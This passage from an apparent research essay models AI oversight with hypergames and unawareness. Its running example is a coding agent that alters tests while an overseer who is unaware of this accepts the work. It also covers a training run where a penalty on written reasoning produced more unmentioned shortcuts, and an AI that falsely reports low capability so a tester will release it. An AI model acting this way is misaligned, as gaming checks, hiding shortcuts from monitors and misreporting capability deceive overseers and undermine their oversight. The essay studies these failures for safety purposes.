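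The overseer's decision depends almost entirely on payoffs for an event it can't describe. The payoff from reviewing is especially hard to set, because it depends on whether a reviewer would notice something nobody involved has thought of. Schipper (2021) treats the payoffs as an input to the model, as ordinary game theory does, and does not explain how a player should arrive at them.

The "something else" may also be good. Schipper discusses a game in which both players want the same result. One player can stop, which gives each of them 4, or continue. He stops because the safest way of continuing seems to be worth only 3, and he does not know that this route could give the other player a further action. If he adds "something" to his game tree and values it highly enough, continuing becomes his only rationalizable choice. Halpern and Rêgo mention the opposite effect in war, where a country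 that suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon may become more willing to make peace.

The probability $s$ is easier to discuss than the payoffs. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, points out that people can bet on something new turning up even though they cannot bet on any particular novelty. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to an undiscovered species. One family of rules, for which Schipper gives a foundation in terms of choices, sets the probability that observation $n+1$ will be new at

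$$\frac{\alpha k + \theta}{n + \theta},$$

where $k$ is the number of different things seen so far in $n$ observations. A higher $\theta$ means a stronger initial expectation of novelty, and a higher $\alpha$, which must be below 1, means that past novelties count more as evidence of further ones.

Suppose an overseer has examined 200 pieces of an agent's work and found 12 kinds of behaviour. With $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, a rule Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, the chance that the next piece shows a new kind is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes it 7/201, or about 3.5%. At that higher chance, given the figures in the table, the overseer should review the work if the unknown behaviour could be as bad as −100, but not if it could only be as bad as −20.

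Such rules assume that every observation comes from the same process, so it doesn't matter whether the novelties came early or late. That may be reasonable for one agent doing one kind of work. The assumption fails when the developer replaces the underlying model or gives the agent a new tool, which is when an overseer has most reason to expect something new. After such a change, the record of 200 tasks provides little evidence about $s$. It provides no evidence about $x$ or $y$, with or without a change.

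### Who is unaware of what?

An overseer usually decides to use an AI agent before knowing what situations the agent will meet. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats this as a choice between two probability distributions, one over the problems the person would face alone and one over the problems the agent would face. The distributions differ because a more capable agent gets into different situations. This improves on analyses that compare a person and an AI system on the same list of tasks. But overseers can only give probabilities to problems they can list, and the agent may face some they have never considered.

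The AI agent can also be unaware of some of its own actions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) extends a standard model of repeated decisions, the Markov decision process, to a decision maker who does not know every available action. A first-time video-game player, for example, may think the arrow keys are the only controls. The model adds a special action called "explore", which has some chance of revealing a new action. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) explains that the decision maker's ability to learn to act well depends on how this chance changes after repeated failures. If the chance of finding a particular action is $1/(t+1)$ on attempt $t$, persistent exploration will eventually find it. The probability of never finding it is one half if the chance is instead $1/(t+1)^2$.

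An agent can therefore discover new actions while it works, so an overseer's list that was complete on the first day may later be incomplete. The same arithmetic applies to testers who explore what an agent can do. A long run of tests that reveal nothing new is reassuring only if further tests would have had a good chance of finding something.

The agent may be able to tell the overseer what she has overlooked, but Francetich and Schipper's results on hiring suggest that whether it does so depends on whether it would gain. In their model, a buyer is unaware of some of the costs a contractor might have. If she has overlooked only high costs, every contractor who has such costs tells her about them, since otherwise her contracts would not suit him. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her. In ordinary models of disclosure, a buyer who hears nothing about a product's quality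 suspects the worst, but an unaware person cannot treat silence as a warning because she does not know there was something to disclose.

An AI agent may be unaware of some of the overseer's possible actions. Suppose the coding overseer has a free automatic check that compares the test files before and after the task, and otherwise works like a review. The overseer then gets 10 if the agent solves the task and −1 if it catches altered tests. An agent that knows about the check will solve the task, because it would get nothing for altering the tests. An agent that has not thought of such a check, and expects the overseer to accept the work, will alter the tests and get caught. The overseer therefore does better in this game if the agent knows about the check, though an overseer who wants to find out how the agent behaves may still keep it secret.

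A language model probably wouldn't be unaware of such a check in the strict sense, since a model that has learned from a lot of writing about software could probably describe file comparisons if asked. More likely, it doesn't know whether this overseer uses one, which is ordinary uncertainty, or doesn't consider the possibility while working on the task. Similarly, many overseers would recognise that tests could be altered as soon as someone mentioned it. An overseer who relies on a check being secret also risks losing the way Alice does in Feinberg's example, where the other player knows about her secret action.

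## Whether a mistaken picture survives experience

Experience corrects some mistakes in an overseer's picture of the game but not others, depending on what is wrong with the picture and what the overseer gets to see. Even so, an overseer who has examined hundreds of pieces of an agent's work ought to understand the agent better than one who is delegating for the first time.

### Learning and discovery

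Schipper distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds possibilities she had not conceived of. The coding overseer learns about the agent's ability when it sees the agent solve a hard task. It makes a discovery when it first finds altered test files.

Tada (2022) explains in *Unawareness of Actions and Myopic Discovery Process in Simultaneous-Move Games with Unawareness* that learning cannot replace discovery. Learning only shifts probability among the possibilities a player already has in mind, so discovery is needed to add an action that nobody has conceived of.

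In Schipper's delegation example, the principal gets nothing because the agent takes an action she has never thought of. After this surprise, her game tree has three branches for the agent instead of two. She predicts that the agent would take the third action again, so next time she does the work herself. She now knows every action, and her picture of the game stops changing.

Schipper argues that the first outcome should not count as an equilibrium. Game theorists usually think of an equilibrium as a steady state that players would keep to once they had learned how the others play. The first outcome can't be a steady state, because it destroys the picture that led the principal to delegate. Schipper calls a game self-confirming if rational play in it changes no player's picture. The original delegation game is not self-confirming, but the version with the principal's enlarged tree is.

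### Play can settle while a gap remains

Players can reach a self-confirming game without discovering every action. In Schipper's second example, the principal also has an action that the agent does not know about. If the agent took one of its familiar actions, she could respond with this one and give both of them their best result. The agent cannot foresee that response, so it prefers the action that she has overlooked. Once the agent takes it, she discovers it and stops delegating. She therefore never gets the chance to use her own hidden action, and the agent never discovers it. She would gladly tell the agent about it, but this game gives them no way to communicate.

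An accident in the first round would produce a different gap. Suppose the agent takes the familiar action by mistake, and the principal replies with her extra move. The agent now knows about that move and has good reason to choose the familiar action every time. The principal keeps delegating, and both get their best result. She never finds out about the harmful action, so her picture of the game stays as incomplete as it was at the start, despite her perfect record with this agent.

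Schipper proves that in every finite game with unawareness, some course of rationalizable play leads to a self-confirming game. That game has a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. The players' pictures eventually stop changing because a finite game has only so many actions to discover and the players don't forget any. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone's final picture is complete, or that players avoid large losses while making their discoveries.

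Schipper assumes that players care only about the current round, so nobody gives up any payoff now to explore. He also assumes that all players know their own payoffs when a round ends. The coding overseer would then discover altered tests as soon as it accepted them, because it would receive −20, a payoff that appears nowhere in its two-column table. A real overseer may suffer the loss months later, when the faulty program fails, and may blame something else. *Adaptation Procedure in misinformation games* (2025) depends on a similar signal, since players in its model revise a wrong description of the game after receiving payoffs they did not expect.

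Players can find it especially hard to discover actions of their own that they are unaware of, because no other player can demonstrate them. Tada gives an example in which Alice is unaware of her own second action and Bob is unaware of his. In each pair of payoffs, Alice's is listed first.

| | Bob's first action | Bob's second action | Bob's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's first action** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
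| **Alice's second action** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's third action** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both start with their first actions and then always choose the best reply to the other's last move. Each could get 5 by switching to its second action, but neither knows it has a second action, so they continue with their first actions and get 3 each. In the full game, the two pure-strategy equilibria would give them only 1 or 2 each, so both benefit from their ignorance. Tada proves more generally that players who respond in this way eventually stop needing to revise their pictures of the game, although they may keep alternating between several actions.

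### Wrong ideas about preferences

A player who knows all the actions but is wrong about what another player wants has nothing to discover in Schipper's sense, but can still be surprised. Sasaki and Kijima illustrate this with a boy and a girl who choose separately between a boxing match and a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers the concert, but each would rather attend either event together than go alone.

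Suppose he believes that she has no interest in boxing, and she believes that he has no interest in music. He goes to the concert to be with her, and she goes to the boxing match to be with him. Both are surprised and have a reason to find out what went wrong, but they can't work it out from this outcome alone. He might conclude, also mistakenly, that she prefers boxing.

Now suppose he believes that she is happiest when she shares his hobby, while she still believes that he has no interest in music. They both go to the boxing match, as each expected. Sasaki and Kijima show that these mistakes can last through any number of dates under two conditions. No information reaches either of them unless they look for it, and both accept the outcome without frustration. A friend's remark could break the first condition, and her visible boredom could break the second. An overseer could likewise receive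 information without looking for it, through a report of an incident at another company.

Players can also correct their pictures by watching each other's moves. Gharesifard and Cortés describe a method called swap learning in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*. If another player's move changes the outcome from $x$ to $y$, the observer concludes that this player prefers $y$ to $x$. If the observer's picture ranks $x$ above $y$ for that player, the observer swaps the two.

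Sasaki and Kijima's earlier example, in which the players settle on B with Y although both would prefer A with X, shows how this works. The first player's picture of the second player's preferences is wrong:

| | Second player's outcomes from best to worst |
|---|---|
| **Real preferences** | A with X, A with Y, B with Y, B with X |
| **First player's picture** | B with Y, A with Y, A with X, B with X |
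| **Picture after one swap** | B with Y, A with X, A with Y, B with X |

The swap happens if the first player chooses A and then sees the second player switch from Y to X. It reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order from three to two and makes A with X an equilibrium in the first player's picture, so the players could now settle on the outcome they both prefer. But the first player gets this evidence only by choosing A, and it has no reason to do so under its original picture.

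Swap learning always reduces the mismatch between the observer's picture and the other player's real preferences if the other player is rational and the observer sees the moves correctly. A move made by mistake or to mislead can make the picture worse. The method only reorders outcomes already on the observer's list, so it could not reveal altered tests to the coding overseer.

Even when the conditions hold, some error may remain. *Hypergame Theory for Decentralized Resource Allocation in Multi-user Semantic Communications* (2024) applies swap learning to a transmitter and a receiver, and proves that their errors shrink to a local minimum, which need not be zero. *Dynamic Hypergame for Task Assignment in Multi-platform Mobile Crowdsensing Under Incomplete Information* (2026) counts a solution as stable once the error stops changing, so a solution can be stable while everyone is still somewhat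 wrong.

### New probabilities for old possibilities

A discovery also changes the probabilities of the old possibilities. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that keeps them in proportion to one another, comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. If the new possibility gets probability $\delta$, an old possibility $E$ gets

$$P_{\text{new}}(E) = (1-\delta)\,P_{\text{old}}(E).$$

The name fits because ordinary Bayesian updating reverses the change. If the player later rules out the new possibility, updating raises the remaining probabilities in proportion, back to their old values.

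Keeping the proportions is sensible if the discovery doesn't affect which of the old possibilities is more likely. The objection is that it often does. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an agent is strong, solving 90% of its tasks, or weak, solving 60%. The overseer starts with even odds and sees the agent pass the tests on one task. The overseer concludes that the agent solved the task, so its probability that the agent is strong rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

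The overseer then hears that agents can alter tests. Suppose it thinks either kind of agent would alter them in a third of the tasks the agent cannot solve. The probability that this pass came from altered tests is then 0.1.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the discovery: solved the task** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **After the discovery: solved the task** | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| **After the discovery: altered the tests** | 0.02 | 0.08 |
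| **After the discovery: total** | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The second row follows reverse Bayesianism exactly. But a weak agent fails more often and so has more chances to alter tests, which lowers the total probability of a strong agent from 0.60 to 0.56. If agents altered the tests after every failure, the odds would return to even, because both kinds of agent would always pass. If the overseer made the discovery by catching this agent altering the tests on this task, the agent would be four times as likely to be weak as strong. The old odds depended on the belief that only a solved task could pass, so the overseer has to reconsider the old evidence as well as assign some probability to the new possibility.

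### What passed checks leave standing

A passed check is evidence against a possibility only if the check is more likely to fail when that possibility is true. At equilibrium in the coding example, the agent alters the tests in 2/19 of its tasks. If a check catches altered tests with probability $d$ and never fails honest work, this agent passes $n$ checks in a row with probability $(1 - 2d/19)^n$.

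| Chance that the check catches altered tests | Agent passes 20 checks | Agent passes 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 11% | under 0.01% |
| **50%** | 34% | 0.4% |
| **10%** | 81% | 35% |
| **0%** | 100% | 100% |

A hundred passes on a good check practically rule out this behaviour, but if the check only covers whether the tests pass, the overseer could collect passes forever without learning anything about whether the tests were altered. The overseer could also fail to notice the problem, since choosing a better check requires some idea of what the current one might miss.

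Even after an agent passes many reviews, the overseer can also be wrong about why it behaves well. If the overseer in the coding example reviews half the work, altering the tests is worth only 4 to the agent on average and solving the task is worth 6, so the agent always solves the task. An agent that would never alter tests has the same perfect record. The overseer may conclude that the agent is trustworthy and cut reviews to a tenth of the work. Altering the tests is then worth 7.2 on average, so the first agent starts altering them. Good behaviour under frequent review is therefore weak evidence about behaviour under rare review.

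An overseer who reviews nothing gets even less evidence. Each review lowers its payoff by 2, so reviewing one in twenty tasks at random would lower its payoff by an average of 0.1 per task. If the agent altered every test, these reviews would reveal the problem after about twenty tasks on average, provided the reviewer looked at the test files. But under the two-column table, the overseer has no reason to accept even that small loss unless it suspects that the table is incomplete.

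### A penalty that hid the evidence

Overseers also act on AI systems, and their actions can change what they later observe. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and safety researchers can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

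Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% measures how often certain language appeared, so it doesn't mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer of its shortcuts. If shortcuts increased by the same 26% as their signs, the model mentioned only about 10% fewer of them and took roughly four times as many without mentioning them. An overseer who relied on the language alone would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

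Suppose an overseer had applied this penalty deliberately to reduce shortcuts, and had judged its success by reading the model's reasoning. The overseer would have seen less talk of shortcuts, as it expected. But it would have seen the same thing if the model had only stopped mentioning them, because the penalty also discouraged mentioning them. The penalty would therefore have weakened the evidence that could have corrected the overseer's mistake. Like the couple who both go to the boxing match, the overseer would have seen nothing surprising that prompted a closer look.

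Google's researchers could see the problem because they also examined the solutions. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile, and advised developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

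The run doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything. Training makes behaviour that scores well more common. If a shortcut scores worse when the model mentions it, silent shortcuts will spread even if the model doesn't know that anyone reads its reasoning. A small advantage is enough. If each training update raised the odds of a silent shortcut over a mentioned one by 1%, the silent share would go from 11.2% to 36.4% in about 150 updates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for measuring such pressures.

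The Google figures can be explained without giving the model a subjective game of its own, but the run does not rule out strategy. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and the reported figures show how often the model was silent, not why. An experiment that changed only whether the model expected someone to read its reasoning might provide evidence of strategy. If the model were silent more often when it expected a reader, an analyst would have some reason to give it a subjective game that includes the overseer.

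## Hypergames compared with games of incomplete information

John Harsanyi's theory of incomplete information, like hypergame theory, allows players to disagree about payoffs, available moves and one another's beliefs. An analyst can therefore use either one to give an AI system beliefs about its overseer. Economists adopted Harsanyi's theory, while hypergames developed separately in operational research and systems engineering. Harsanyi's theory can express most of what hypergames can, and in those cases hypergames may add only vocabulary. But hypergames can also represent actions that one side has never thought of, which Harsanyi's theory cannot.

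### Types

If two players don't know each other's payoffs, the first needs expectations about the second's payoffs, about the second's expectations of the first's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by combining everything that only one player knows into that player's type. A type determines the player's payoffs and the probabilities the player assigns to the other players' types. The game starts with an imaginary lottery that draws a type for each player. Players see only their own type, but they all know the odds. This turns ignorance of the rules into ignorance of the outcome of a chance move, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

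In symbols, a Bayesian game is

$$G^b = (N, A, T, p, u),$$

where $N$ is the set of players, $A$ contains their actions, $T$ their possible types and $p$ the beliefs of each type about the others. The payoffs $u$ can depend on types as well as actions. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a plan for every type, in which each type maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs and the plans of the other types.

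A wrong payoff is easy to encode. If the overseer thinks that reporting failure is worth 3 to the coding agent when it is worth 7, the analyst gives the agent two types, one for each value, and has the overseer put probability 1 on the wrong one. The analyst can encode a missing action less directly, by adding it to the table with a disastrous payoff. Harsanyi argued that, for predicting play, lacking a strategy is equivalent to having one that always gives a disastrous payoff, since the player won't use it either way.

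Whether a player is uncertain about actions or about payoffs also depends on how the analyst describes the game. In one of Harsanyi's examples, an army does not know how many guns the enemy has. If a strategy means firing a certain number of guns, the army is unsure which strategies the enemy has. If it means firing a certain percentage of them, the army knows the enemy's strategies but is unsure how much damage each would do.

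### The coding example with four types

Sasaki and Kijima turned this trick into a general procedure for rewriting hypergames. In the level 1 coding example, the overseer's table lacks a column for altered tests, so the procedure adds one.

| Overseer's extended table | Agent solves the task | Agent reports failure | Agent alters the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer accepts** | 10, 6 | 2, 3 | $c$, −∞ |
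| **Overseer reviews** | 8, 6 | 0, 3 | $c$, −∞ |

The −∞ ensures that the agent in this table never alters the tests. The overseer's payoff in the new column is an arbitrary constant $c$, because the hypergame doesn't specify it. The agent's table already has all three columns, so it doesn't change.

Each table then gives rise to two types, one for each player. Every type is certain that its opponent has the same table.

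| Type | Its table | What it does in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **The real overseer** | extended table above | accepts |
| **The agent that the real overseer imagines** | extended table above | solves the task |
| **The overseer that the real agent imagines** | full table | reviews 1/4 of the time |
| **The real agent** | full table | alters the tests 2/19 of the time |

The two real types do exactly what the hypergame predicted at level 1. Sasaki and Kijima prove their results only for pure strategies, but the argument also works for the mixed strategies here, because each pair of types with the same table plays its own ordinary game.

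### What the rewriting preserves

Write $t_i^i$ for the real type of player $i$, the one with $i$'s own subjective game. Sasaki and Kijima prove that a combination of moves $a^*$ is a hyper Nash equilibrium if and only if the rewritten game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium $s^*$ with

$$s_i^*(t_i^i) = a_i^* \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

This result uses subjective priors, which are each type's own beliefs about the others. A second result uses an objective prior, which gives the actual probabilities of the types. Here, that prior puts probability 1 on the real overseer meeting the real agent. The second result concerns best response equilibria, in which each player's move is the best reply, according to its own table, to what the others actually do. Every best response equilibrium of a hypergame is also a Nash equilibrium of the rewritten game with the objective prior. The converse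 holds if everybody knows who is playing and no table omits an action that another player has.

The coding example violates the last condition, and the two models then give different results. The hypergame has no best response equilibrium in pure strategies. If the overseer accepts, the agent's best reply is to alter the tests, and the overseer's original table has no payoffs for that. In the rewritten game, accepting while the agent alters the tests is an equilibrium, but only because the filler $c$ makes accepting and reviewing equally good against altered tests. With the true payoffs of −20 for accepting and −3 for reviewing, the overseer would review. An analyst who uses the second result for missing actions should check whether the answer depends on the filler.

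Sasaki and Kijima (2016), in *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, extend the comparison to beliefs about beliefs. When they rewrite a hypergame as a Bayesian game, each viewpoint in the hierarchy, such as the overseer's idea of the agent's idea of the overseer, becomes a separate type, so the new game has infinitely many types. They prove that all players' actions are subjectively rationalizable if and only if the players' real types choose those actions in some Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

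An equilibrium can match such a weak condition because the rewritten game treats imagined partners as separate types from the real people, so neither person has to be right about the real partner. The two people who know every payoff but go to different meeting places are still in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the rewritten game, because each is replying to an imagined partner who goes to the same place.

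Stable hyper Nash equilibrium, in which the outcome surprises no player, has no counterpart among existing Bayesian concepts. Sasaki and Kijima count this as an advantage of hypergames. The advantage seems small, since an analyst can look for a Bayesian equilibrium in which the real agent acts the same way as the agent the overseer imagines. Their argument that hypergames take less effort to solve is more persuasive. If each player takes its own payoff table to be common knowledge, the analyst only has to solve one table per player, while the Bayesian version needs a plan for every imagined type.

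### The common prior

Under the common prior assumption, players' beliefs differ only because they received different information. In Harsanyi's terms, every type calculates its beliefs from the odds of the same lottery. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) notes that several basic results in economic theory rely on this assumption and that it makes models easier to solve, though critics find it implausible or even meaningless. Harsanyi assumed a common prior in most of his paper but also extended his theory to players whose beliefs cannot be derived from one.

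The rewritten coding game needs that extension because the real overseer gives probability zero to the type of agent it is facing. A lottery could produce all four types' beliefs by drawing the two types with the extended table half the time and the two types with the full table the other half. But that lottery would never draw the real overseer and the real agent together, and under any lottery that could, the overseer would have to give the real agent's type a probability above zero.

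The rewritten game still has an equilibrium. Kojevnikov and Song prove that Bayesian equilibria exist without a common prior for a wide class of games, under a condition that always holds when the number of types is finite. But it is hard to interpret this equilibrium as a steady state that players reach by learning. With a common prior, an overseer that believes 5% of agents alter tests meets such agents 5% of the time and can check its estimate. The overseer in the rewritten game has correct beliefs only about an agent that does not exist, so no experience could have taught it this equilibrium.

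The Bayesian game that reproduces a hypergame is therefore unusual, but this does not make hypergames better, because players in a hyper Nash equilibrium also reply to opponents who may not exist. *Adaptation Procedure in misinformation games* contrasts Bayesian players, who "know that they do not know", with misinformed players, who are unaware that they do not know, and concludes that Bayesian games cannot capture the second kind. That conclusion is too strong, because the four types reproduce a misinformed overseer's choices. It is true of Bayesian games whose common prior gives the actual situation a positive probability.

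### A list the overseer cannot have in mind

An analyst can write down all four types, but Harsanyi's method also requires the players to know the list. The overseer would then know that some agents alter tests and be certain that this one doesn't. An overseer who has never thought of altered tests can't hold those beliefs. Sasaki and Kijima accept this but reply that it doesn't change the predicted moves.

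The choice between the two models does make a difference after the first surprise. Suppose the overseer finds altered tests, which it had given probability zero. Bayes' rule then gives no answer, because it would require dividing by zero. The overseer might conclude that it is facing the other type of agent, or it could just as well keep its old view, decide that the agent made a mistake disastrous for itself, and go on accepting. An overseer that had been unaware that tests could be altered would instead add a column to its table and ask what the agent gains. Sasaki and Kijima themselves point out that the new picture may give the action a high payoff where the extended table had a very low one.

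Halpern and Rêgo found a similar limit for games with unawareness. The generalized Nash equilibria of such a game correspond one to one to the Nash equilibria of a standard game in which every player is aware of every move. This correspondence fails for sequential equilibrium, which also requires players to respond sensibly to unexpected moves.

### Why one list of states is not enough

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that, under a few modest conditions, a single list of possibilities cannot represent an unaware overseer, however it is used. They give the example of someone who contracts to have a house built without foreseeing that city rules will forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the rules, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

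Let $\Omega$ be the set of states, where each state completely describes one way the world might be. An event $E$ is a set of states, such as all the states in which the agent alters the tests. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the overseer knows $E$, $U(E)$ is the set in which it is unaware of $E$, and $\neg$ means "not". The theorem uses three conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K \neg K(E)$ | An overseer unaware of altered tests does not know that they occurred, and does not know that it does not know |
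| $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$ | The overseer never knows that altered tests are what it is unaware of |
| $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$ | An overseer unaware of altered tests is also unaware of being unaware of them |

Standard models add necessitation, $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, which means that a person always knows whatever is true in every state. Then

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K \neg K(U(E)) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset,$$

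so the overseer is never unaware of anything. The first step uses the third condition, and the second applies the first condition to $U(E)$. By the second condition, "the overseer does not know that it is unaware of altered tests" is true in every state. By necessitation, the overseer must know this, but an unaware overseer can't.

Dropping necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if a person knows obvious truths about the things she is aware of, such as that altered tests are altered tests, the three conditions still allow only trivial unawareness, in which someone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

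Some later authors dispute how much this proves. Rathke (2023) argues in *On the state-space model of unawareness* that necessitation is false of people who are unaware of something, and proposes a revised version that allows for unawareness in a standard model. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* argues that the theorem does not establish its conclusion, and that standard spaces can represent at least two of the three kinds of awareness the paper distinguishes. A standard model may therefore be enough to represent an overseer who knows that tests can be altered but forgets this while writing a checklist.

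The more common answer is to use richer structures. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's and the player's descriptions of the world. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) separates the two with a generalized model that allows real unawareness among several people. The model has several state spaces, some of which describe the world in a smaller vocabulary than others. In the states the overseer considers possible, "the agent alters the tests" is neither true nor false. The proof then fails at its last step. The sentence about the overseer's unawareness is true in every state whose vocabulary can express it, but it cannot be expressed in the states the overseer considers possible, so the overseer does not know it.

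A hypergame avoids the theorem more crudely, by giving each player a separate table and no common list of states.

### Seeing the same game but reasoning less deeply

Even an overseer with a complete and correct table can go wrong. In level-k models, players agree about the game but differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. A level 0 player chooses without considering the others, for example at random. A level 1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level 2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy models, a player expects the other players to be a mixture of all the lower levels. *CHBench* (2025) uses models of this family to measure how well language models reason strategically.

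Here is what players at each level do in the full coding game if level 0 players choose every action equally often.

| Level of reasoning | Overseer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | reviews | solves the task |
| **2** | accepts | solves the task |
| **3** | accepts | alters the tests |
| **4** | reviews | alters the tests |

The level 1 overseer reviews because, against a random agent, reviewing is worth about 1.7 on average and accepting about −2.7. The level 2 overseer accepts because it expects a level 1 agent, which solves the task. If it meets a level 3 agent instead, the agent alters the tests and the overseer accepts them, as in the level 2 hypergame.

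The remedies are different, though, because the overseer in the hypergame needs to hear about altered tests, while the level 2 overseer already knows about them and needs to think further about when the agent would use them. Their choices in this game would not distinguish the two overseers, but asking each to list what could go wrong might. The levels in level-k count steps of best response, so they are not the same as hypergame levels.

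The two approaches can work together. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) gives each player in a guessing game a subjective game that includes its beliefs and reasoning level. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) notes that recent tests of this kind focus on whether language models exhibit strategic reasoning but do not isolate the mechanism behind it. A model may therefore make the level 2 choice without taking two steps of reasoning.

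### Which oversight problems fit a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model suits an overseer who is unsure what an agent wants. The overseer can assign probabilities to several values for how much the agent loses from a failed audit, and revise those probabilities as results come in. A hypergame in which the overseer assumes a single wrong value doesn't represent this doubt. A Bayesian overseer can still be badly wrong, but can learn if they gave the true value some probability and the results depend on that value.

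The same goes for an overseer that is unsure what kind of agent it has. Suppose the overseer knows that some agents can alter tests and assigns probability $\theta$ to having one. Both sides know $\theta$, and the agent knows its own type. If $\theta$ is below 2/19, the overseer accepts everything and an agent that can alter the tests always does. If $\theta$ is above 2/19, the overseer reviews a quarter of the work, and such an agent alters the tests with probability $2/(19\theta)$.

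| Chance that the agent can alter tests | Overseer reviews | An agent that can alter tests does so | Overseer gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | never | always | 8.5 |
| **20%** | 1/4 of the time | 53% of the time | 6.8 |
| **100%** | 1/4 of the time | 10.5% of the time | 6.8 |

The overseer can also calculate the value of further information. Suppose $\theta$ is 20% and a reliable test could show both the overseer and the agent which kind of agent it is. The overseer's expected payoff would then be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6.8, or about 9.4, so the test is worth up to about 2.5 per task. In a hypergame where the overseer is mistaken, it has no reason to use the test.

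An overseer who has never thought of altered tests can't use this table, because it has no $\theta$ to enter. An analyst can enter zero on its behalf and correctly predict that it will accept the work, but can't predict from that zero how it will react to an offer of the test. An overseer who had considered altered tests and ruled them out would decline, whereas an unaware overseer would learn of the missing action from the offer. It would then have an ordinary Bayesian problem, starting with estimating how common such agents are.

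## When tester and AI system disagree about what is being tested

In the coding example, the overseer has the wrong picture of the game. An AI system can also be mistaken, for example about what a test is for. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) analyses a game in which a human tests whether an AI system is honest about its abilities, while the system thinks she is checking for dangerous abilities.

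### An honesty test mistaken for a capability test

The AI system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system knows its capability and reports "high" or "low". The tester then decides whether to release the system, which gets a payoff of 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. The tester and the system have different pictures of the rest of the game.

| | Real game, as the tester sees it | AI system's picture |
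|---|---|---|
| **What the tester sees before deciding** | the capability and the report | only the report |
| **Tester's payoff from releasing the system** | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| **Tester's payoff from not releasing it** | 0 | 0 |

If both sides understood the real game, the tester would release the system whenever its report matched its capability. The system would therefore report honestly, and both would get 1.

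In the AI system's picture, the tester relies on the report to avoid highly capable systems. If she releases the system only after a low report, the system should report low whatever its capability. She would then learn nothing from the report, but releasing the system would still be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to her, which is more than 0. Always reporting low is therefore part of an equilibrium in this picture, and the system expects a payoff of 1 every time.

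When its capability really is low, the report is true and the tester releases it. When its capability is high, she sees that the report is false and rejects it. The average payoffs are

$$\text{AI system: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8, \qquad \text{tester: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9.$$

The mistake leaves the system 0.2 and the tester 0.1 worse off than in the honest outcome. The resulting outcome is not an equilibrium in either picture. In the real game, a highly capable system would get 1 instead of −1 by telling the truth. In the system's picture, the tester cannot single out the false reports, and she would lose by rejecting low reports. The outcome is still a hyper Nash equilibrium, because each side plays its part of an equilibrium in its own picture.

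The AI system prefers a low report only because it is wrong about both what the tester can see and what she is looking for. If it knew that she could see its capability, but still thought she was looking for danger, it would expect its report to make no difference. If it knew that she wanted honesty, but thought she could not check and would take its word, it would expect her to release it after either report.

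The tester loses little because she can check. If she couldn't, and released the system after every low report, she would get only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The loss of 0.1 doesn't count the value of what she learns. This system cares only about release, so if it understood the test it would pass every time, and she would never find out that it lies when it expects a lie to work.

### Diagrams that contain beliefs

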